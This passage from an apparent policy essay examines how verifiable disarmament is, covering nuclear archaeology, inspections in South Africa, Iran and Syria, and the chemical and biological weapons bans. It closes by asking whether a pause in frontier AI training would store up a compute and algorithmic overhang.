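Inspectors could check production records against the plants themselves, a method the physicist Steve Fetter proposed in 1993 and called nuclear archaeology. In many of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, the fuel sat in large blocks of graphite, which contained traces of other elements. Neutrons gradually changed the mixture of isotopes in those traces as the reactor ran. Scientists can drill out small samples, measure the mixture, and estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's lifetime, and so how much plutonium it could have made. A government that forged its logbooks would find it very hard to alter the isotopes throughout a reactor core to match.

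Under good conditions, nuclear archaeology may estimate plutonium production to within a few per cent. For a state that had made 100 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 2 per cent would be 2 kilograms, less than a weapon's worth. For the United States, which produced 103.4 tonnes in its own reactors, the same error would be about 2 tonnes, hardly more accurate than the existing accounts. The method works well for exposing a large lie about production, but it cannot show where the plutonium went afterwards.

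It also depends on what is left to sample. The American reactors at Savannah River used heavy water and have no graphite core, so scientists would need to sample permanent metal parts instead. Enrichment plants are harder still to check. Inspectors can analyse the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, but an operator can run the same centrifuges in different ways, and may have mixed or reused the leftovers. Environmental clean-up tends to destroy evidence, so a government that intends to disarm can help by preserving old reactors, waste and records until inspectors have studied them.

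### South Africa

South Africa is the only country where inspectors have had to account for a home-built nuclear arsenal after it was dismantled. It had built six simple uranium weapons, dismantled them in secret, and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about them until 1993. The IAEA's inspectors had therefore never seen the weapons and had to reconstruct what had existed without the designs and many other documents, which South Africa had already destroyed.

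South Africa's government let the inspectors go "any time, anywhere". They interviewed staff, visited former weapons sites and used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced. The result differed from the declared stock, but by little enough that measurement error could explain it. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the case that proving a declaration is complete requires much more access to places and information than checking the items it lists.

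South Africa is an encouraging example but a very favourable one. It had one small enrichment plant for weapons uranium, and its programme had lasted less than two decades. Its government wanted to end the country's isolation, so it had good reason to help, and no nearby rival was waiting to exploit a mistake. Even so, the IAEA took until 2010 to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium for weapons alone, made in many reactors, and its government would have to answer questions from its main rivals about every reactor.

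### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

Inspectors can also lose track of material they once accounted for. Before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, and the agency knew the size of Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that in November 2026 the agency could not verify that stock or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency said it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted material, though it has not found that Iran did so.

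The IAEA calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that the longer inspectors go without tracking material, the less they can trust the old figures. If cameras and seals show that nobody has opened a container, inspectors do not have to measure it again. Once that record is broken, they have to find and measure everything again, and in Iran some of it may be under rubble. If inspectors returned and recovered 95 per cent of the near-weapons-grade uranium, the missing 22 kilograms would contain about 13 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly half a significant quantity. They might never find out whether it had leaked away or somebody had taken it.

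Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency has never inspected. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi, the agency's head, said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the enriched uranium was still near the plant.

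Diplomacy has not restored access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections would resume, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran stopped implementing the agreement after the UN reimposed sanctions that month. Iran has not provided the special report that its inspection agreement requires after an event such as an attack. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant but no other important facility. In November Grossi proposed a gradual return, and Iran replied that talks could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack it again.

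Critics of abolition can fairly point out that inspectors in Iran lost access when a crisis became a war, which is when other governments most wanted to know what Iran was doing. A great power in a disarmed world might also expel inspectors in a crisis, either because it was rearming or because it feared that they were choosing targets, and a rival couldn't tell which from their absence. But because of earlier inspections, the IAEA knew how much uranium Iran had when it lost access, so other governments could at least work out the worst case.

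Iraq is a more worrying precedent. Inspectors had visited its declared sites for years, but its secret weapons programme came to light only after the Gulf War in 1991. At the time, the IAEA mostly checked material and sites that states had declared. Its members approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which requires participating states to report much more about their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors enforcing a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons would need at least these powers, and probably the right to demand access to any building they found suspicious.

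### People who might talk

The best source of suspicion may be a person who knows about the cheating. If, as Schelling remarked, only a whistle-blower endangers a hidden stock, then secrecy depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of telling outsiders, independently of the others. A secret shared by 100 people then has an 86 per cent chance of coming out within 20 years (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86), compared with 18 per cent for a secret shared by ten.

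Insiders are much more likely to expose a factory than a cache, because a secret programme to produce plutonium or assemble weapons would need hundreds or thousands of workers. Hiding a few containers of existing material might need only a handful of trusted officers, although their successors would have to learn the secret as they retired. Insiders also don't decide independently whether to reveal a secret. Those who guard a weapons store may share the same loyalties, and a dictatorship can threaten their families.

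Insiders can reveal a great deal, and may be punished for it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona plant, described its weapons work to The Sunday Times in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, and Iraq then handed inspectors a large collection of documents it had withheld. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that a disarmament treaty require every state to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations. Such a law would work best in countries with independent courts and newspapers, so their governments would find it harder to cheat than others would.

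Informants can also be wrong or lie. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball invented stories about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used them to justify invading Iraq in 2003. In a world without nuclear weapons, a false report could do as much damage as a missed violation, because even a modest alarm might start a race to rearm. Inspectors would need to be able to check tips quickly by visiting the places informants named.

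It also matters whom informants report to. In November 2026 the American State Department was offering $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi had to assure Iran that his agency would try to protect confidential information. An international body that took reports directly and protected informants might draw fewer such objections than a rival government offering a reward.

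### A limit on what could be hidden

Together, these methods could set an upper limit on how much a state had hidden, but could not prove that it had hidden nothing. If the accounts of a state's past production show an unexplained gap D, and the typical error in those accounts is σ, inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that the hidden stock is smaller than D + 1.64σ. The table assumes what would be a very good result, with no unexplained gap and an error of 2 per cent of everything the state ever produced.

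| Plutonium ever produced | Hidden stock could be as large as | Weapons at 8 kg each | Weapons at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 3.3 tonnes | 410 | 820 |
| 10 tonnes | 330 kg | 41 | 82 |
| 1 tonne | 33 kg | 4 | 8 |
| 100 kg | 3.3 kg | none | none |

The limit is lowest for small nuclear powers and highest for the United States and Russia, which would probably worry most about each other. Including highly enriched uranium would raise it further. Kahn thought complete disarmament required ruling out every violation, and accounting cannot come close to doing that for the largest powers.

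But the limit is a worst case, and most of the material inside it probably does not exist as a usable stock. If it did, its owner would still have to turn it into weapons, and informants, satellites and surprise inspections would be more likely to expose a large hidden effort than a small one. Finished warheads also need maintenance. Many modern designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, which a state could not easily replace without a working source. A hidden stock of such warheads would slowly become less useful, although simple designs without tritium would last much longer.

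Governments could also lower the limit before eliminating the last weapons. Inspectors could spend decades measuring waste, sampling reactors and tracking warheads through dismantling while each side still had an arsenal and could therefore tolerate a mistake.

In a world without nuclear weapons, even a rough limit on what a rival could have hidden would help a government decide how much protection it needed. In the earlier race example, a rival with ten hidden weapons could destroy all ten sites where a state planned to rebuild its own. If inspectors could guarantee only that the rival had fewer than 41, the state would need at least 41 sites to be sure that one survived. If they could guarantee fewer than four, ten sites would be plenty. With a limit of 410, a state could hardly build enough sites, and would have to rely on good relations or on its rival's inability to turn hidden material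 into weapons in time.

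## The chemical weapons ban as a verified zero beside a working industry

The world has yet to try living without nuclear weapons, but most states have been trying to live without chemical weapons since April 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Many still have chemical industries that could make new weapons, probably sooner than most of them could build a nuclear bomb. If the ability to rebuild makes a disarmed world unstable, there should be some sign of it under the chemical weapons ban.

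### A ban defined by purpose

Many poisons have ordinary uses, whereas nuclear weapons are hard to mistake for anything else. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, and waterworks use it to purify drinking water. The convention's drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody makes, keeps or uses it to harm people through its toxicity. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) points out that this applies even to chemicals on none of the convention's lists.

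Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article I, which India has written into its own law (NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*), also forbids "any military preparations" to use them. Members had to destroy their old weapons factories or convert them to peaceful work. A country may therefore own a plant that could make a nerve agent, but it may not keep one on standby for that purpose. A nuclear treaty on the same lines would allow civil enrichment plants and forbid virtual arsenals, so the convention's record is much stronger evidence about ordinary latent capability than about virtual arsenals.

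Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals and plants a government must declare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to some of these plants. The table gives the number of industry inspections in 2025, as reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
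|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close relatives, in small amounts for research, medicine or protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial uses that could also serve a weapons programme | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk and that could also serve a weapons programme | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals that are on none of the lists | 130 |

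The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that worsening security and rising travel costs might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

Inspectors visit only a small share of industrial sites each year. By 2014 members had declared more than 5,000 sites, and inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of them in 17 years, according to the American Chemical Society. If there are still about 5,000, then 200 inspections a year cover 4 per cent of them, or an average of one visit per site every 25 years. If the OPCW chose sites at random, a government that secretly made weapons in one plant would have about an 18 per cent chance of an inspection there within five years (1 − 0.96⁵). In practice the OPCW visits the riskier types of site more often, so an ordinary plant would wait longer. The visits are also cooperative,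 and the inspectors mainly check that a declaration is accurate.

Nuclear inspectors would have an easier job in this respect. More than 80 of the convention's members have chemical plants subject to inspection, according to an OPCW release in Diplomat Magazine, while only about 30 countries have ever had plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. These nuclear plants are also bigger and more distinctive than chemical plants.

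### The inspection nobody has requested

Because a cheat would not declare its secret sites, the convention gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW searches any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need a very similar provision to deal with hidden warheads.

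There is no record of any member requesting a challenge inspection. For years, the United States accused Iran of violating the convention but did not request one. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and that one of the targets was a questionable choice.

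Governments hesitate partly because an accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because somebody moved the evidence during the 108 hours, the accused will claim innocence and may demand a search of the accuser's own laboratories. These problems would remain under a nuclear treaty, but fear might lead governments to speak up anyway, since one that suspected a rival of hiding nuclear warheads would have far more to lose by keeping quiet.

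A nuclear treaty could also let the inspectorate itself demand searches, so that no government had to make the accusation. The OPCW cannot do this. Its Director-General told members in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

### Reaching zero, and paying for it

The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. According to India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the destruction of these stockpiles ended on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky processed the last American rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent.

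Destroying the declared stockpiles took 26 years, although the original deadline was ten years and the longest permitted extension was another five. For about the last five years, the United States was the only member with a declared stockpile left. Russia had finished in 2017 and did not rearm in response. A nuclear treaty could hardly survive such a delay. If Russia had destroyed its last nuclear warhead while the United States kept some for another five years, Russia would have been in roughly the position Schelling feared, for about sixty times as long as the 30-day monopoly in the earlier example.

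Japan is still destroying the chemical munitions its forces abandoned in China before the end of the Second World War. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items it has declared, and the OPCW's head insists that the destruction period cannot end until the rest are gone. Hardly anyone thinks these munitions threaten the balance of power, whereas a few forgotten nuclear warheads would be an emergency.

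The inspectors are now running out of money. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that about €20 million of the year's contributions, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived, and that all departments would pause operational work from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)). The United States, the largest contributor, had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for 2026 by October, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it had paid nothing more by November, the €13.6 million it still owed made up about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve. Dallafior warned that unless the overdue payments arrived very soon, she would have to suspend planned operations from 1 January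 (Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026)).

Peter Wilson predicted that factories for rebuilding weapons would be neglected after abolition, and the same could happen to inspectors. Three years after the last declared chemical stockpile was destroyed, the OPCW is still missing a quarter of its annual budget of about $91 million, a trivial sum for its richest members. A nuclear treaty could require members to pay several years in advance, so that one government could not halt inspections by paying late.

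### What Syria kept

Syria joined the convention in the autumn of 2013, soon after rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count, in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined to avert air strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile. President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

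From 2014, inspectors reported gaps and contradictions in the Syrian declaration. They eventually listed 26 unresolved issues and came to suspect that more than 100 other locations had been part of the programme. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time its staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. But the inspectors could not find what was missing while Assad remained in power.

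Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Over the next year or so they visited 20 locations, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected thousands of documents, but by March 2026 they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues.

The large discovery came in May 2026. The Syrian government said it consisted of 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions resembling those fired at Ghouta (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). Police had detained 18 people, including senior officers. The UN's head of disarmament called the findings a "momentous discovery" (Global Issues, 2026, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). In August Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes this as the first destruction of this kind since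 2014.

A smaller episode shows how easily evidence can disappear even when a government wants to help. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the inspectors that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, then had to postpone their visit because the area was unsafe. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later, they said somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. If the cylinders had been nuclear warheads, no rival would have accepted this account without much more proof.

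Syria therefore hid at least 79 munitions for more than twelve years from inspectors who already suspected it. That many nuclear warheads would be a larger arsenal than the one SIPRI attributes to North Korea. Warheads would be harder to hide in some respects, since inspectors could check the state's accounts of fissile material, and a Syria-sized nuclear industry would have few plants. But the inspectors' main problem in Syria was access, and they would have the same problem with warheads. The insiders who could have told them where to look mostly talked after the dictatorship fell.

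### Poisonings and tear gas

Syria was a weak country that lost control of much of its territory, but Russia is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. About five months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill from a related poison.

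Britain blames the Russian state for both attacks. In November 2026 its government repeated the charge in a statement to the convention's members (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The government also said that Russia had "highly likely" killed Navalny in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog. Russia denies responsibility.

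These cases show why the drafters defined the ban by purpose. Novichok agents were not on any schedule in 2018, and members added them only the following year. Epibatidine is not a traditional warfare agent. The definition still covers both, and the Director-General confirmed in March 2026 that it makes no difference whether a poison comes from an animal or a laboratory. But inspection could do very little about them, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount, which no plausible number of factory visits would find.

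The same fact makes the violation tolerable in military terms. Killing one person is a crime and may frighten exiles all over Europe, but it does not change the balance between armies. Many other violations of a chemical ban would also be small enough to meet Kahn's standard for a tolerable violation, whereas the smallest possible violation of a nuclear ban would be a bomb that could destroy the centre of a city.

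The ban faces a harder test in Ukraine, which says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Laboratories working for the OPCW have confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, and in November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). According to Western intelligence, Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them. Russia denies the accusations and says Ukraine uses tear gas and chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

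The laboratory results show what was in the trench, but do not by themselves establish who put it there. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. For attacks elsewhere, its members would have to grant a mandate case by case, and so far they have not done so for Ukraine.

Punishment has followed the pattern that Perkovich and Acton expected. The United States bombed Syria in 2017 and again, with two allies, in 2018. After Salisbury, Western governments expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and failed to win it back in November 2026, when it received 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). Losing a council seat is embarrassing, but it would not deter a great power that thought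 a secret nuclear weapon might save it in a war.

### A race that has not happened

Despite these failures, there has been no general race to rebuild chemical arsenals, though dozens of countries could have started one. They knew from about 2014 that Syria had probably cheated, and from 2018 they had reason to suspect Russia. Yet none of Syria's neighbours is publicly known to have built a chemical arsenal in response, and neither Britain nor the United States has resumed production.

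The war in Ukraine comes closest to the major war in Schelling's scenario. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention and have large chemical industries, and they have been fighting the biggest European war since 1945 for more than four years. Apart from the accusations about chloropicrin, battlefield complaints are mainly about tear gas. There is no public evidence that either army has used nerve agents in combat or returned to mass production of chemical weapons.

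Lack of interest in chemical weapons is probably not the only reason countries don't rearm. In the 1980s, before the convention existed, Iraq used poison gas extensively against Iran, and Iran started its own chemical weapons programme, which it acknowledged after joining the convention. The ban, the inspections and the disgrace of breaking the rules may all have helped to prevent another chemical arms race, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

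The chemical weapons ban is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a disarmed world must be unstable whenever governments can rebuild a banned weapon and think some rivals may cheat. It does not show that a nuclear ban would be equally stable, because the stakes are so different.

### Why a nuclear ban might fare worse

Chemical weapons have rarely decided a war. Gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1 per cent of the military dead. Germany had a large stock of nerve agents in 1945 and surrendered without using them on the battlefield. Assad's hidden chemical bombs did not keep him in power when rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024.

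Defences also make a large difference. An army that learns of a rival's chemical programme can issue more masks and protective suits within weeks, and the convention encourages members to help one another with protective equipment. Attackers may still gain something, because troops in protective suits tire quickly and fight badly, but the side without chemical weapons can keep fighting. Shelters offer much less protection against nuclear weapons, especially for cities and the few plants where a government could build weapons of its own.

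In the earlier assurance game, being left behind meant a loss of 20, and a government did better to rearm once the chance that its rival would rearm passed a tipping point of about 6 per cent. Suppose that with chemical weapons the loss from being left behind is only 5, compared with 4 when both sides rearm, and that sanctions and disgrace raise the loss for rearming alone from 1 to 4. The tipping point then rises to 4/(4 + 5 − 4), or 80 per cent, so even widespread suspicion of cheating would not start a race. The calm since 1997 is therefore what we would expect, on Schelling's own reasoning, from a less decisive weapon.

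Another difference is that many of the countries that gave up chemical weapons were still protected by nuclear ones. Seven members of the convention have nuclear weapons, and about thirty more rely on American nuclear protection. When the United States gave up chemical weapons, it lost one way to retaliate but kept a much more powerful one. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons would have no stronger weapon to fall back on.

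Most members of the chemical weapons ban have neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed protector, so nuclear weapons are not the only reason the ban works. Iran ratified the convention less than ten years after Iraq's gas attacks, although its enemy Israel had nuclear weapons and did not ratify. Egypt has stayed out, citing Israel's nuclear arsenal. Nuclear disarmament might therefore remove an obstacle to the chemical ban in some regions while removing a safeguard in others.

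### The biological ban, which has no inspectors

Some defenders of nuclear abolition point to an even less demanding precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, although laboratories all over the world have the equipment and skills to produce them. At the Hoover Institution conference in 2010, Drell and Jeanloz offered it as a hopeful analogy, as did Acton and his co-authors. If states can ban germ weapons while the knowledge and technology behind them keep spreading, perhaps they can ban nuclear weapons too.

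Ford did not find this reassuring. He described the treaty as essentially normative, because the technology is so widespread that nobody has managed to design a system to verify or enforce compliance. He wrote that some states refuse to join, some members quietly keep weapons programmes, and many states could make weapons at short notice. He doubted that either supporters of disarmament or the nuclear powers would accept a nuclear ban on those terms.

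He was surely right about that. But his answer concerns whether governments would accept such a treaty, and the biological weapons ban is also evidence of what happens when a major power breaks one. The Soviet Union helped draft the ban, then built a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak near a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. The ban survived even though it had no inspectors, and the United States never resumed making biological weapons.

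The United States stayed calm for a less encouraging reason, which was that it still had nuclear weapons. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and according to his speechwriter William Safire, he reasoned that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If a government uncovered a secret nuclear programme of that size in a world without nuclear weapons, it would have no such response ready.

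Ford also notes that some countries might want nuclear weapons specifically to deter chemical or biological attack. Abolition would therefore make it more important to enforce the chemical and biological bans. In Mazarr's book on virtual arsenals, the historian Philip Zelikow worried that a state might threaten to use biological weapons to stop its rivals from rebuilding their nuclear weapons in response to a breakout.

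## Whether pausing frontier AI would store up a sudden jump

Under the chemical weapons ban, governments gave up their weapons but kept an industry that could make more. A pause in frontier AI would also leave an industry in place, and that industry might become much more capable during the pause. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Companies train these systems using enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". A pause would stop companies from training more capable systems, but people could keep using existing ones.

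Chips and training methods might keep improving during a pause. If companies applied these improvements all at once when it ended, the result would be a rebound, a period of faster progress than normal, and everyone else would have less time to adapt. Writers on the subject call the accumulated computing power a "compute overhang" and the methods not yet used at large scale an "algorithmic overhang".

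### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slightly different "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), one that could occur without a ban. Researchers might discover the software for human-level AI late, when there were already enough computers to run a great many copies of it at high speed.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for building advanced AI sooner. He thought an earlier start would probably make the change more gradual, because there would be less spare computing power to exploit. Later that year Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, used it to argue against a pause. She expected very rapid progress once the limits were lifted, and thought safety research would stagnate during a pause without better systems to study. A critic replied that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every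 limit.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a compute or algorithm overhang among 14 ways a pause could do harm. Bostrom adds that if AI capabilities then jumped, people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and governments could then no longer control it.

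Some supporters of slowing AI down share the worry. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) compares computing power left unused under a long international agreement to "dry tinder", because it could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for such an agreement. It thinks unused computing power matters less for a pause by the United States alone, which could last only about a year before China caught up.

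Both sides therefore accept that an overhang is possible. They disagree about how large it would be, how quickly companies could use it, and whether a government could control its release.

### How much two years could store

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI systems has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause. If training methods also improved threefold a year, so that each year companies needed only a third as much compute for the same result, that would add a factor of nine over the two years. Together, these changes would make a training run at the end of the pause equivalent to one with 144 times as much compute at the start.

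Threefold a year is close to the middle of the published estimates, but they vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over two years, better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of eight on the central estimate, but the factor could be as low as 3.3 or as high as 28. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier estimated a halving time of about nine months for image-recognition systems, also with wide uncertainty. Both estimates rest on older systems, so the current rate may be quite different.

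The factor of 16 needs even more care because it measures how much compute companies use, which depends on their spending as well as their chips. The price of computation has historically halved only every two to three years, so most of the recent growth must have come from higher spending. If spending stopped growing during the pause, cheaper chips would let a company buy 1.6 to 2 times as much compute after two years.

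The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. The last column converts each total into months of progress at the old rate of 12-fold a year.

| During a two-year pause | Growth in compute | Improvement in methods | Combined | Progress stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue at the old rate | 16 | 9 | 144 | 24 months |
| Both doubling times are twice as long | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 months |
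| Spending stops growing, and methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7 months |
| Neither improves | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

A pause would probably slow progress in both chips and AI methods. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from the forecasting group AI Impacts, points out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. If AI companies expected to be unable to train larger systems for years, chip makers would have less reason to design new chips or build factories. Investors might move their money elsewhere, and students might choose other careers. Methods could also improve more slowly, because researchers discover some improvements only through large experiments, and others are useful only in large systems.

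However, AI companies also need chips for inference, which means running the systems they already have. Under the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project suggests, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. They would keep earning money and could spend it on more chips. Unless other rules prevented it, they could switch those chips to training on the day the pause ended. The group adds that companies might prepare training data in advance, and that human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. Such a pause would cost the industry relatively little, but for the same reason it would probably leave a larger overhang than one that also reduced demand for chips.

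A government could also limit the supply of chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, lists as open questions whether a slowdown should cover chip accumulation and whether an overhang would be dangerous. Limiting only one input may not help much. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs. It concludes that if advanced AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency could greatly increase the maximum speed of later progress, partly because companies could run more AI systems as researchers at the start.

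The number of copies matters because training a system takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on an AI Impacts post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading system in 2023, on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the chips used for training could run 1,250 copies. If a new system could do useful AI research, a company with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies for this work. This is close to Bostrom's original worry of 2014, and it applies even if the first training run after the pause is no larger than the last one before it.

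### Catching up or carrying on

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens when a company resumes training after a pause. In one, its systems catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays every later advance by two years. He thinks the truth is between the two, but does not know where.

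The next table shows when three AI systems that would normally take 12, 24 and 36 months to develop would be finished if a pause lasted from month 0 to month 24. In the "full catch-up" column, progress returns to the old trend within six months by running at five times the normal speed. In the "half catch-up" column, companies have stored 12 months of progress and use it over a year, so progress runs at twice the normal speed.

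| Without a pause | Full catch-up | Half catch-up | Old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 26 | Month 30 | Month 36 |
| Month 24 | Month 29 | Month 36 | Month 48 |
| Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 60 |

Even with full catch-up, the pause delays the first system by 14 months and the second by about five. But if the second system is the dangerous one, getting to it from today's systems takes only five months after the pause, instead of 24 months without a pause. Safety researchers would have much less time to study the systems in between, and governments would have less time to respond to them.

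Whether this is a good exchange depends on what people could do during the pause. Two years would be valuable for writing laws, training inspectors, and solving safety problems in existing systems, but less valuable if the most important problems appear only in more capable systems. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more useful when dangerous systems are near, because researchers then have better systems to work with and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. On that view, losing a month just before a dangerous system arrives would do more harm than gaining a month now would do good.

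After a two-year pause, AI companies would find it difficult to catch up fully within six months. A company learns from each training run how to do the next, so it would do better on a run with ten times the compute if it had already completed a smaller one. After two years without practice, it might waste much of its new computing power. New systems also contribute to further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and staff, producing useful data, and helping researchers write code. A company that had released nothing better for two years would have fewer of these benefits than if there had been no pause.

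The AI Impacts post dates from 2023, when AI systems did much less of the research. If they can do most of it, spare chips can partly replace the researchers a company failed to recruit. The company could then catch up faster than the history of human-run laboratories suggests, although experiments would still take time.

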